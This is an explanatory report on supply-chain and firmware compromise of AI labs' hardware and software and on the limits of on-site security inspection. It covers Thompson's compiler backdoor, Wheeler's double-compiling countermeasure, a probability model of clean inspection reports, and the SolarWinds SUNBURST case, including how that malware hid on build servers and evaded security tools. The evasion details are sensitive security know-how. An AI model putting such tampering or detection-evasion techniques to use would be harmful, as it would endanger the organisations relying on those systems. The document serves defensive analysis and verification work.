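# Supply-chain and firmware compromise and the limits of on-site security inspection

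## What an on-site inspection sees and what a lab inherits from its suppliers

Supply-chain compromise is tampering with a product or service before it reaches its user, or through a supplier's later updates. AI labs have reason to worry about it because their chips, circuit boards, operating systems and much of their software come from other companies, which buy from further companies in turn. In an on-site inspection, outsiders examine a lab's premises, equipment, records and staff practices. If they find sound locks, sensible file permissions, complete logs and no breach, they have good evidence about how the lab guards its doors and accounts, but much less about whether somebody altered the equipment before the lab unpacked it.

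Governments are the most likely to want an on-site inspection, largely because model weights can be stolen. Anyone who copies the weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, can run the model without paying to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a stolen model would pose risks similar to those of an openly released one, potentially without any of the safeguards, though no publicly confirmed theft was known as of December 2025. If two states agree to limit what their labs train or deploy, a thief who takes the weights from a lab in either state can run the model outside the agreement, so each state has a stake in the other's security. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as an answer to how the US and China could check each other's compliance, and they count protecting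 weights against theft among the tasks that must start early. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) traces concern about such theft through US policy documents and through Chinese industry reports going back to 2021.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), an informal digest of the same work, describes international inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras. That scheme is mainly concerned with tampering by a host state that wants to hide chips or misreport their use. Finding tampering by a supplier, which the host may not know about, requires a different search. The choice of inspectors makes that search harder. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) compared past treaties and found that bilateral ones use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under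 an AI agreement on that model, the inspectors would come from the government that the lab suspects of wanting its weights, so the lab would have reason to keep them from looking inside its machines.

### One server, from the chip up

An AI server is a computer built around several accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running models. NVIDIA, the largest supplier, designs its chips and contracts out their manufacture, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and Guo and Tomlinson (2026) observe in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that model developers increasingly do the same. The design is a set of files on the designer's computers, and a lab that buys finished chips never holds them. An inspector at the lab can do little more to check the chip design than count the chips and read their markings.

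Most customers are on a different continent from the factories that make their chips. TSMC and Samsung produce NVIDIA's silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. The fast memory in an AI accelerator shares a package with the processor, so an inspector who opens a server sees only the outside of a sealed unit containing silicon from two or more companies. Manufacturers test their chips with the design in hand, but Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips still pass today's manufacturing tests and later return wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Those defects are accidental, whereas someone who altered a chip on purpose would design the change to pass the same tests.

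Next, contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the products. The lab first handles the hardware on delivery. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) sets out tests for that stage, chiefly for US government departments, and a machine that fails goes back as defective. The tests rely on a small security chip on the motherboard and on certificates that, as the NSA notes, vendors and manufacturers create. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, built a similar method for checking that a computer's internal parts are genuine, which also relies on information that vendors store in each device. Both methods compare a server with its maker's description of it. They should detect a part swapped after the maker wrote the description, but a server tampered with earlier will still match it. Inspectors can repeat these checks at the lab. They can also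 open the case and look for parts that don't belong, provided they know what the board should look like.

Firmware is software, stored in a hardware component, that starts or runs that component at a level below the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* covers the firmware in a single server, including that of the main processors, the accelerators, the switches that connect them and several smaller controllers. For a full rack of its GB200 systems, NVIDIA lists further firmware for the power shelves and network switches. Network cards and disk drives also have their own. The lab receives the first versions already installed and downloads later ones from the supplier.

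The most sensitive firmware runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. A BMC can change startup settings and install firmware on other components, so whoever controls it is well placed to control the rest of the server. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA warned in 2023 that operators often overlook basic protections for BMCs. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that HD Moore, founder of the security firm runZero, had found many of the weaknesses he identified in 2013 still in place.

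*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, a study by NVIDIA's own security researchers, gives an idea of what it takes to look inside this layer. The researchers examined BMC firmware that is common in data centres and was written by an outside firm, American Megatrends. Working from an image of the device, without source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working attacks, then helped American Megatrends patch the flaws. These were programming mistakes, and one of the largest hardware companies in the world needed a specialist team to find them. Inspectors on a short visit will rarely manage as much. They can check the firmware version each component reports against the maker's list, but that report comes from the component under suspicion. The NVIDIA researchers add that intruders in a BMC can persist in ways that are "difficult or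 even impossible to detect".

The operating system and drivers are easier to see. Cisco's getting-started guide for one of its AI servers describes a machine that runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux from the British company Canonical, with NVIDIA's drivers and network firmware and Micron's drive firmware. Four companies have therefore contributed to the machine before the lab adds anything. The lab first handles this software at installation, and again at every update. Inspectors can list each package and compare its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, with the one the publisher provides. A match shows that the lab runs what the publisher released, but not whether the release itself was compromised.

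The top layer consists of machine-learning libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which supply ready-made parts for building and training models. Engineers at technology companies and volunteers write most of this code in the open, and a lab downloads it afresh many times a year. This is the only layer where an inspector could in principle read every line, but each library pulls in other packages, which pull in more. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, which relied on a component called torchtriton. The attacker used a malicious package with the same name. A lab that installed the malicious package would have been following its ordinary procedure.

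All of this assumes that the servers are at the site being inspected. Many labs rent computing from cloud companies, and some training runs now span several sites. Microsoft, for example, connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre to train a single model. Inspectors who visit the lab's offices may therefore see none of the hardware.

### Inherited compromise and the ways in

An inherited compromise is one that a lab gets from a supplier, without a break-in at the lab. It usually takes the form of an implant, which is hardware or code secretly added to a product to give someone access or control.

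An intruder has to get past the lab's own defences, perhaps with a stolen password, and may leave a trace in the access logs. A disloyal employee already has authorised access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted in a US court of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including designs for custom hardware, and also describes people who obtain IT jobs under stolen identities. Intruders and disloyal staff both act inside the area that the lab's locks and logs cover, so inspectors who check those records have a chance of finding evidence, even if the thief tried to hide it. With an inherited compromise, the tampering happened in someone else's factory or on someone else's build server, and the lab's records contain a purchase order, a delivery note and perhaps an approved update, none of which looks irregular.

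The 18 flaws in American Megatrends' firmware were inherited weaknesses, but an attacker would still have had to reach a particular lab's BMC and exploit them, and that break-in may leave evidence on the site. If a corrupt engineer at a chip company tampers with its chips, the company has an insider problem, while the lab that buys the chips has an inherited one. An implant that steals weights also has to get them out of the lab. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres limit the rate at which data can pass through their gateways. A review of outgoing traffic is probably the best evidence on inherited compromise that an ordinary visit can collect, though it can only catch an implant that has begun to send data.

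Tampering can occur at three points, and each poses a different problem for inspectors. *Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, lists more stages, most of which fit one of these three points.

The first place where a product can be compromised is its maker. An attacker may alter the build tools, the source code, or the system image that the factory copies onto each machine, and every customer can then receive the same altered product. The maker's reference copy, which is supposed to be untampered, can contain the same alteration, in which case comparing the two finds no difference.

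Tampering in transit affects fewer machines. Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer, altering it and sending it on. ITPro's *NSA intercepted international shipments of computer hardware* describes the practice, drawing on a leaked 2010 report. Counterfeit parts that reach a legitimate distributor enter the supply chain at about the same stage. Comparing units is more likely to reveal a compromise here, since the altered unit should differ from others in the same production run, but someone must have a clean unit and think to compare.

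Equipment that is clean on arrival and on the day of the inspection may later be compromised by an update delivered through a channel that the lab has good reason to trust, as happened to customers of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Labs cannot simply refuse updates. NVIDIA's researchers urge operators to patch their BMCs aggressively. Their findings support this advice, but every patch is another delivery from outside the lab. Cisco's guide also warns that the compatibility of firmware and drivers can change, which makes it hard to freeze one component while the others are updated.

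### NIST's draft on AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson's analysis is an official attempt to set out these threats specifically for AI data centres. NIST published it on 27 July 2026 as the first public draft of Special Publication 800-239 and took comments until 25 September. It is voluntary for private firms, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have ended up in federal procurement rules.

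Guo and Tomlinson's draft describes hostile actors, including states, who target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors, steal designs or enable sabotage. They attribute part of the danger to demand for AI hardware, which is so strong that it has shortened innovation cycles and left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. They give no example of a hardware attack, but for software they cite torchtriton and NullBulge, a criminal group that poisoned code on the sharing platforms Hugging Face and GitHub in 2024. They also count training data and ready-made models from third parties as software risks that a lab inherits. They rank threats to firmware integrity among the most significant that AI data centres face, because firmware runs with high privileges beneath many of the usual security controls and survives a reinstalled operating system or even a new disk.

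Yet the introduction excludes the supply chain from the document's scope, along with personnel, buildings and the site perimeter, and leaves them all to a related initiative. The two passages are compatible, because Guo and Tomlinson name supply-chain threats as things that can harm the computing environment but offer no rules for vetting suppliers. Their six groups of remedies concern access, monitoring, trust, human approval, fault tolerance and security by design. The remedy that comes closest is a hardware root of trust, a component that everyone assumes works correctly and that all other integrity checks rely on. It helps against altered firmware, but it also comes from a supplier.

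They also recommend "zero trust", in which every user and device must prove its identity for every request, and say that it keeps an attacker from the model even if one component is compromised. That seems too strong as a general claim. An accelerator has to hold the weights in usable form to compute with them, so a compromised accelerator can obtain them through legitimate requests.

Inspectors looking for a ready-made checklist would not find much help in older standards either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of the most widely used ones, concludes that they were not written with AI training in mind. It singles out the firmware in accelerators, network cards and switches as adding to what an operator must trust, and notes that buyers have little leverage because so few companies sell the hardware. Its advice includes vetting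 firmware providers, which nobody can do from inside the lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places hardware supply chains among the security measures likely to take years, rather than those the industry could adopt fairly quickly. The SL5 Standard, a proposal for defending AI labs against the most capable states, is one attempt to start on these slower measures.

In the NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson write that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", while AI systems change so often that operators need automated logging in real time. They are discussing compliance with rules on sensitive data and don't apply the point to suppliers, but it also holds for firmware inspections. If inspectors record every firmware version in a data centre on Monday, an administrator can make that record out of date on Tuesday by installing the supplier's next update, without breaking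 any rule.

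## Theoretical arguments: why a clean inspection leaves the question open

Many checks that inspectors can run at a lab depend on a program that somebody else wrote. To compare a driver's fingerprint with the publisher's, for instance, they need a program that computes fingerprints, and an attacker may have tampered with that program too. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this problem famous in his Turing Award lecture.

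### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write human-readable source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the machine instructions that the computer runs. Security reviewers usually read the source code and assume that the executable matches it. Thompson (1984) attacked that assumption in three steps in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Ken Thompson began with the old programming puzzle of writing a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can include any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

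He then turned to the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so the existing version compiles each new one. Suppose its programmers want to add a symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose numeric code is 11. The first time, they have to write the number 11 in the source code. Once they have compiled and installed that version, they can delete the number and define the symbol in terms of itself, because the installed compiler already contains the value. Every later version will handle the symbol correctly, although the number 11 no longer appears in the source.

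Thompson changed a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his choosing as well as the user's real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled itself. He described compiling this version once, installing it, and then restoring the original source code. A reviewer would then find nothing wrong with the source code of either program, yet every new login program would contain the back door and every new compiler would keep adding it.

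Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who described it in a 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an early operating system. He also reports that Thompson carried it out. Another group at Bell Labs, where Thompson worked, adopted the altered compiler. Thompson had also altered their disassembler, the tool that displays an executable's instructions, so even people who examined the executable itself would have seen nothing odd.

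Wheeler wrote in 2009 that nobody ever detected Thompson's compiler attack, but he has since corrected this on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Because of a bug that a more careful attacker would have avoided, the compiler grew by one byte each time the group recompiled it. They noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the copying mechanism, though Thompson is not sure they ever understood what they had found.

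Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of checking source code changes this. He used the compiler as his example, but he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even processor microcode. He expected malicious changes to be harder to find at lower levels of a system, which would make compromised firmware hard for inspectors to detect.

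Inspectors who distrust the lab's computers can bring their own laptop, but someone else compiled its software and made its chips. They can examine the laptop first, but only with tools from other suppliers, which they would also have to trust. Thompson suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, and inspecting the lab tells inspectors very little about those people.

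Thompson's argument shows that this kind of tampering is possible but gives no reason to think it is common. The attack is also somewhat fragile, because it has to recognise future versions of the programs it targets. Wheeler notes that a change in those programs can disable the attack or make it misfire in a way that reveals it. He adds that an attacker can allow for this by planting several back doors that recognise their targets in different ways.

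### Wheeler's double compilation

Several obvious remedies fail. If users compiled everything from source themselves, a corrupt compiler would corrupt whatever they compiled. Real compilers are too big and change too often for users to check the executable against its source by hand. If several groups compile the same source independently and all get an identical program (a reproducible build), they have ruled out tampering on any one group's machine, but not a corrupt compiler that they all share. Users who switch compilers have to trust a different supplier instead.

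Wheeler uses the different compiler to check the original one, a method he calls diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer had proposed it in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler worked out the assumptions, proved formally that the method works if they hold, and tried it on real compilers. In the simplest case the supplier of a compiler, A, publishes its source code and claims that A compiled itself. The tester then does the following:

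1. Compile A's source code with A. The result should be identical to A, which confirms that the tester has the right source code and settings. A corrupt compiler can pass this step.
2. Compile A's source code with T, an independent compiler that the tester trusts. Call the result B.
3. Compile A's source code again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will look quite different from A, because T translates source code into instructions in its own way. But if A matches its source code, A and B are two translations of the same program and should behave in the same way. Wheeler illustrates this with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so A and B should produce the same executable from the same source code. If A contains Thompson's back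 door, the copy of A that A makes will contain it too, but C will not, and the comparison will fail.

Wheeler applied the method to four compilers. One was GCC, a large compiler used in industry. Another was a small compiler containing a self-copying Trojan horse that had been planted deliberately, and the method detected it.

The main assumption is that T is trusted, which for Wheeler means that the tester has good grounds to believe nothing in T would affect this particular test. T may be slow, lack features, or even contain malicious code that has no bearing on A, but it must be able to compile A's source code. A must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and the tester needs a trustworthy machine and a trustworthy way to compare the results. To evade the test, an attacker would have had to plant a back door with exactly the same effect in T. The tester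 can choose T after the attack has taken place, repeat the test with several compilers, or write a compiler in private.

This goes a long way towards answering Thompson, who seemed to require that every tool be clean. Wheeler needs only one tool that the same attacker has not corrupted in the same way, though it can be hard to judge whether a tool is independent in this sense. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building a whole operating system, applied the method using three free software distributions and three versions of GCC, and later a separate compiler. They got an identical result each time. Wheeler welcomes this on his page, but says it raises confidence only to a limited extent because the three systems had so much in common.

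A compiler that passes Wheeler's test may still be malicious, because the test shows only that its executable matches its source code. Somebody has to read the source, and a skilled attacker can write malicious code that looks innocent. The tested copy must also be the one in use, but an attacker who controls the machine the compiler runs on could present a clean copy for testing and run another. Wheeler therefore advises shutting the machine down and reading the program directly from storage.

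In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list thread about Wheeler's dissertation, Evron (2009) wrote that Thompson's problem continues up and down the chain beyond the compiler until people take something on faith. Wheeler replied that testers can count more of the system as part of the "compiler", including parts of the operating system, as long as they have source code and an independent alternative for each part they include.

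Wheeler's method needs source code and a second, independent version of the software, and testers at an AI lab would soon run out of both. NVIDIA's researchers had no source code for the BMC firmware they studied, so they could not have used the method on it. Since so few companies make AI accelerators, a second, independent version of an accelerator's firmware is unlikely to exist. Wheeler thinks the method could in principle extend to chips, but testers would need a way to decide whether two chips are identical, and real chips have small defects that cause false alarms. Manufacturers may also change a layout without telling the chip's designers, so even the designers may not know what the finished chip should look like. And testers can't conclude anything definite about one chip because another passed, even if the factory made both at the same time.

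Anyone with the compiler and its source code can run Wheeler's test without visiting the lab, and can publish the result for every customer. A visit is useful for the smaller job of confirming that the lab's machines have the same copy of the compiler that somebody tested.

### Cohen on virus detection

Inspectors cannot have a program that always determines correctly whether another program is malicious. Cohen proved this in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and again in *Computer Viruses* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered.

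If a perfect virus detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. The program would infect nothing if the detector classified it as a virus, and would infect other programs if the detector classified it as harmless. The detector would be wrong in either case, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. In a review of similar results, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several more undecidable problems in malware analysis, including the detection of behaviour that occurs only when triggered, which is how one would expect a patient attacker's implant to work.

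Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the proof rules out only a detector that is correct for every possible program, not one that is correct nearly all the time. Any real detector that always gives an answer will raise some false alarms or miss some viruses, and its makers choose the balance. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so in principle a detector could step through every state the machine could be in. This is infeasible in practice because even a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has more possible states than the known universe has atoms.

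Cohen wrote that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme", but added that an attacker who knows the scheme can design a virus to evade it. An analyst with one firmware image and enough time may well be able to establish what it does. Cohen proved that it is undecidable whether two different programs behave in the same way, but checking whether two files are identical is easy. That explains why Wheeler took care to end with two files that should match bit for bit.

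The theorem applies equally to a program that an intruder installed last week and one that arrived from the factory, so it can't by itself explain why an inspection should be worse at finding inherited compromises. They are harder to find because they leave less evidence at the lab.

Evans also notes that the theorem does not rule out restricting what a program can do without deciding whether it is malicious. A lab worried about theft could similarly control what leaves the site.

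### A clean report as a test result

Even if inspectors cannot be certain, they can still ask how much a clean report should reassure anyone. Let *p* be the chance, before the inspection, that the lab is compromised, and let *d* be the chance that the inspectors find a compromise if there is one. Assume that they never report a compromise that does not exist, which is reasonable if they investigate every suspicious finding before reporting it.

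The chance that the lab is compromised and the inspectors miss it is *p*(1 − *d*). The chance that they report nothing is 1 − *pd*, since they report something only if there is a compromise and they find it. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a lab with a clean report is compromised after all:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Veterinary scientists reason in this way when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. In a review of these methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) treat a whole programme of negative tests as a single test with its own chance of missing the disease, and use it to calculate the probability that the country is disease-free.

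This example applies the formula to invented figures, since nobody knows the true ones. Of 1,000 similar labs, 200 are compromised, so *p* is 20%. In 100 of these, the compromise happened on site, through an intruder or a disloyal employee, and inspectors find 80% of such cases. The other 100 were compromised through a supplier, and inspectors find only 5% of those, because an ordinary visit can reveal little about firmware or the inside of chips.

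The inspectors find 80 of the on-site compromises and 5 of the inherited ones, so *d* is 42.5% overall. The remaining 915 labs receive clean reports, but 115 of them are compromised. A clean report therefore lowers the probability that a lab is compromised from 20% to about 12.6%. Over four fifths of the missed compromises (95 of 115) are inherited.

If the inspectors then become perfect at finding on-site compromises, they will still miss 95 inherited ones among 895 clean reports, so a clean report will still leave about a 10.6% chance of compromise. The table shows this result and what happens if they get better at finding inherited compromises.

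| On-site compromises found | Inherited compromises found | Clean reports | Compromised labs among them | Chance of compromise after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 915 | 115 | 12.6% |
| 100% | 5% | 895 | 95 | 10.6% |
| 80% | 25% | 895 | 95 | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 870 | 70 | 8.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 840 | 40 | 4.8% |

Inspectors who find 80% of on-site compromises and 5% of inherited ones can gain at most 20 percentage points on-site, compared with 95 for inherited compromises. Raising detection of inherited compromises to 25% would therefore help as much as finding every on-site compromise.

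The chance of an inherited compromise rises from 10% to 10.4% after a clean report, or to 10.6% with perfect on-site detection. It rises because the example assumes that each compromised lab has only one kind of compromise, so ruling out one kind makes the other slightly more likely. If the two kinds were independent, the chance of an inherited compromise would fall to about 9.5% after a clean report, however well the inspectors searched the rest of the site.

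The result depends on how common inherited compromises are. If only 20 of the 1,000 labs had one, with the other figures unchanged, the chance of a compromise after a clean report would be 4.2%, and inherited cases would make up about half of it. Perfect on-site detection would then halve the remaining risk, to 2.1%. Someone who thinks supplier tampering is rare therefore has good reason to spend more on conventional inspection.

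### Whether this case is special

A sceptic could reply that no inspection proves a negative. Inspectors cannot prove that a country has no hidden warheads or that a restaurant has no rats, but people still find inspections useful, so perhaps supply-chain compromise is no different.

A clean inspection does leave the question open. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, a 2024 assessment of whether the country's risk of the sheep disease scrapie is negligible, accepts that absolute proof of freedom from a disease is impossible. In 2013 the European Union replaced the "scrapie-free" country category in its rules with "negligible risk".

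Yet in ordinary cases more work reduces the remaining doubt. *Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) estimated the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were each free of a dangerous fox tapeworm. Ten years of negative results raised the estimate from 50% to 98% or 99% for each country. That is well short of proof, but it is strong reassurance, and testing more foxes would add to it.

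The study's data also show how little a large search can reveal when it looks in the wrong place. Meat inspectors in Sweden checked about 295,000 pigs and wild boars over the decade, but the tapeworm is rare in those animals and its marks are easy to overlook. Under the study's most likely values, these inspections would have produced an expected 0.25 detections if the tapeworm had been in the country, while tests on just under 3,000 foxes would have produced more than twenty. An inspector who examines the outside of ten thousand sealed chip packages is in much the same position as the meat inspectors.

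Better interviews, a longer look at the access logs and a second check of the locks can bring the chance of an undetected on-site compromise close to zero, but they don't reduce the chance of one inherited from a supplier. Return visits may not help either. Ten visits would find about 40% of inherited compromises if each visit had an independent 5% chance of finding one, but the inspectors would be looking at the same sealed parts with the same tools and would probably miss the same things. To do better, they would have to send parts to a specialist laboratory or go to the supplier.

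New deliveries limit how much confidence repeated clean inspections can provide. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of how well Australia would detect polio, finds a similar limit for repeated negative results, because the virus could arrive again from abroad. In its model, the chance that the disease is present just before each round of testing settles at the chance of a new introduction divided by the chance of detection. If a lab's purchases and updates brought a 1% chance of a new inherited compromise every year, and annual inspections found 5% of such compromises, the chance that the lab had an inherited compromise would settle at 20%. A lab that began at 10% could therefore receive a clean report every year while its chance of compromise rose. If inspections found 50% of such compromises, the chance would settle at 2%.

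## Forensic investigations of compromised software: SolarWinds and later cases

Nobody knows how often inspectors would find an inherited compromise. The best evidence comes from reconstructions of attacks that had already been found. Investigators have studied few attacks as closely as the one on SolarWinds, which was discovered in December 2020.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage the servers and other devices on their networks. Orion brought in 45% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2020, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In spring 2020, SolarWinds sent its customers updates containing a back door that intruders had added without the company's knowledge. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022) identifies the intruders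 as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service.

Each group of investigators saw only part of the attack. CrowdStrike and KPMG examined SolarWinds' systems on the company's behalf. FireEye, a security firm and one of the victims, analysed the back door from the customers' side. The SEC quoted internal messages to support its case. The accounts from SolarWinds and the SEC are not neutral, because SolarWinds had an interest in making the intruders look unstoppable and the SEC in making the company look careless.

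### From the break-in to the signed update

SolarWinds' January 2021 post *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the start of the attack to September 2019, the month of the earliest suspicious activity then known. About four months later, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, meaning they were there by January 2019, the month the GAO also gives.

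SolarWinds never established how the attackers got in. It thinks they most likely exploited an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or tricked an employee. According to the SEC's complaint, as quoted by TechTarget, the earliest confirmed access came through a flaw in the VPN, which staff use to connect from outside. A large team with full access to the victim's records initially misdated the break-in by about eight months, so inspectors on a short visit are unlikely to do better.

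The intruders read staff email and studied how SolarWinds built its software. In October 2019, SolarWinds released a version of Orion that contained small changes the intruders had made, and no one raised an alarm. Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, describes the changes as a test of whether altered code could reach the finished product without alerting Orion's developers.

A software company keeps its source code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. To make a release, a build server copies the code and compiles it. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses a program of the same name that the intruders had left on one of SolarWinds' build servers. When the server started compiling Orion, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, which investigators call SUNBURST. It put the original file back after the compiler had finished. CrowdStrike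 dates this copy of SUNSPOT to 20 February 2020.

CrowdStrike also found several safeguards in the malware to keep Orion builds from failing. A failed build would have led Orion's developers to investigate, and they might have discovered the intruders.

The altered program then went through the rest of the normal release process. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) lists updates that SolarWinds signed between March and May 2020 and posted on its website. In June the intruders removed their code from the build environment, six months before SolarWinds learned of the compromise.

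Once a customer had installed the update, SUNBURST could send out information about its host machine, transfer and run files, and disable other services on instructions from outside. Orion servers suited the malware because network administrators expect them to communicate with the rest of the network.

### Why the usual checks passed

SolarWinds found that the intruders never altered Orion's source code repository, so reading the code there would not have revealed the compromise. The code on the build server differed from the code developers could read only during the few minutes of a build. Ken Thompson's compiler also produced a compromised program from clean source code, but SUNSPOT did this more simply, by changing the compiler's input instead of the compiler.

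The compromised Orion updates carried genuine SolarWinds signatures. When a publisher signs a file with its secret key, customers can check that the file came from the holder of that key and has not changed since. SolarWinds signed Orion after the build, when SUNBURST was already inside, so the signature covered the back door too.

Customers' own audits typically check whether software is up to date and comes from its proper source. A customer who had installed the compromised update would have passed both checks. SolarWinds points out that customers who downloaded the update but never installed it were unaffected, although most audits would count not installing it as a failing.

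SUNBURST stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a customer who briefly tried the update on a test machine would have seen nothing unusual. According to CISA's *Malware Analysis Report*, it would not run if it detected certain security products, and FireEye found that in some cases it stopped and tried again later. Inspectors who loaded their own analysis software onto an Orion server could therefore have prevented the malware from running while they looked for it. When SUNBURST communicated with its operators, it disguised the traffic as Orion's routine reports to SolarWinds.

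None of these checks was designed to test whether the program SolarWinds shipped matched the source code its developers had written. SolarWinds now tests for this by building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. The comparison relies on the same idea as reproducible builds, and an attacker would have to repeat the tampering in every environment to get past it.

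### Eighteen thousand recipients and about a hundred victims

News reports have often confused two figures that Anne Neuberger, a US deputy national security adviser, gave in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021). Roughly 18,000 organisations had downloaded the malicious update. The intruders were known to have used the back door to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or about one in 165 of those organisations.

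SolarWinds' estimate is slightly lower than Neuberger's, at fewer than 100 customers hacked through SUNBURST. It is based on a sample of internet address lookups that show which servers contacted the intruders. Neuberger counted compromised organisations during an ongoing investigation and warned that she might find more. The difference between the two estimates is small, given how rough both are.

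The figure of 18,000 is the number of downloads. It includes customers who never installed the update and others who installed it on a server without internet access, where SUNBURST could not reach its operators. SolarWinds has not said how many customers were in each group, so the number of working back doors is known only to be below 18,000.

The larger group also matters to a lab. An organisation with SUNBURST on a connected server had lost nothing yet, but the intruders could have chosen it next, and its staff had no way of knowing. The intruders apparently chose their targets with care. A victim of one supply-chain compromise can become the source of another, and Neuberger said that many of the compromised companies were technology firms, some of whose products could be used to launch further intrusions.

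### The warnings that people missed

SolarWinds has acknowledged two requests for help from customers in 2020 that it now thinks may have been related to SUNBURST. It investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause. The other came in November, a month before SUNBURST was discovered, and SolarWinds did not find it.

According to a 2023 *Wired* report by the computer security journalist Kim Zetter, the US Department of Justice noticed in late May 2020 that a server running a trial copy of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department called in Microsoft and Mandiant, then part of FireEye. The investigators suspected that somebody had exploited a flaw in Orion and asked SolarWinds to look for one. Its engineers found none, the inquiry lapsed in July, and the department bought the full product the following month.

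The investigation had the right server, a genuine symptom, some of the best investigators available and help from the supplier. But the team was looking for a programming mistake, when somebody had added code on purpose. An engineer who searched the source code would not have found the addition, because the source code did not contain it.

The SEC alleged further warnings. Its *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, which announced the lawsuit, said that Brown, the company's security chief, had found it "very concerning" in June 2020 that an attacker might want to use Orion in larger attacks. ProgramBusiness' *SEC Sues SolarWinds Over 2020 Hack Attributed to Russians* adds the claim that attacks on some smaller customers early that year could be traced to an intrusion at SolarWinds. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2023), a security employee wrote in an October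 2020 message that he had "lied" to a customer who asked whether the company had seen similar activity elsewhere. If that is accurate, SolarWinds withheld information from the customer that might have led both of them to suspect the product.

No trial tested these allegations. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims, a ruling that *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024) describes as a limit on the regulator's authority over companies' internal controls. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) announced that the two sides had agreed to end the case on 20 November 2025. The dismissal is "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC said only that it was exercising its discretion. The lawsuit was about what the company told its investors, so its outcome does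 little to settle whether SolarWinds should have recognised the warnings.

### What federal agencies could see

The US government did not discover SUNBURST itself, although nine of its agencies were victims. Schneier on Security's *Latest on the SVR's SolarWinds Hack* (2021) quotes press findings that early-warning sensors US agencies had placed in foreign networks missed the attack. The intruders worked from servers inside the United States, where the law bars the National Security Agency from conducting surveillance. Neuberger conceded that even within federal networks "a culture and authorities inhibit visibility".

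Agencies often lacked the logs they needed to investigate the SolarWinds compromise. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) quotes the main passages of the GAO's audit. Six agencies told the auditors that they had not collected enough data to work out what had happened on their networks. Some agencies kept their logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none. SolarWinds released the first compromised updates in March and the compromise was discovered in December, so even an agency with 180 days of logs had lost the first few months.

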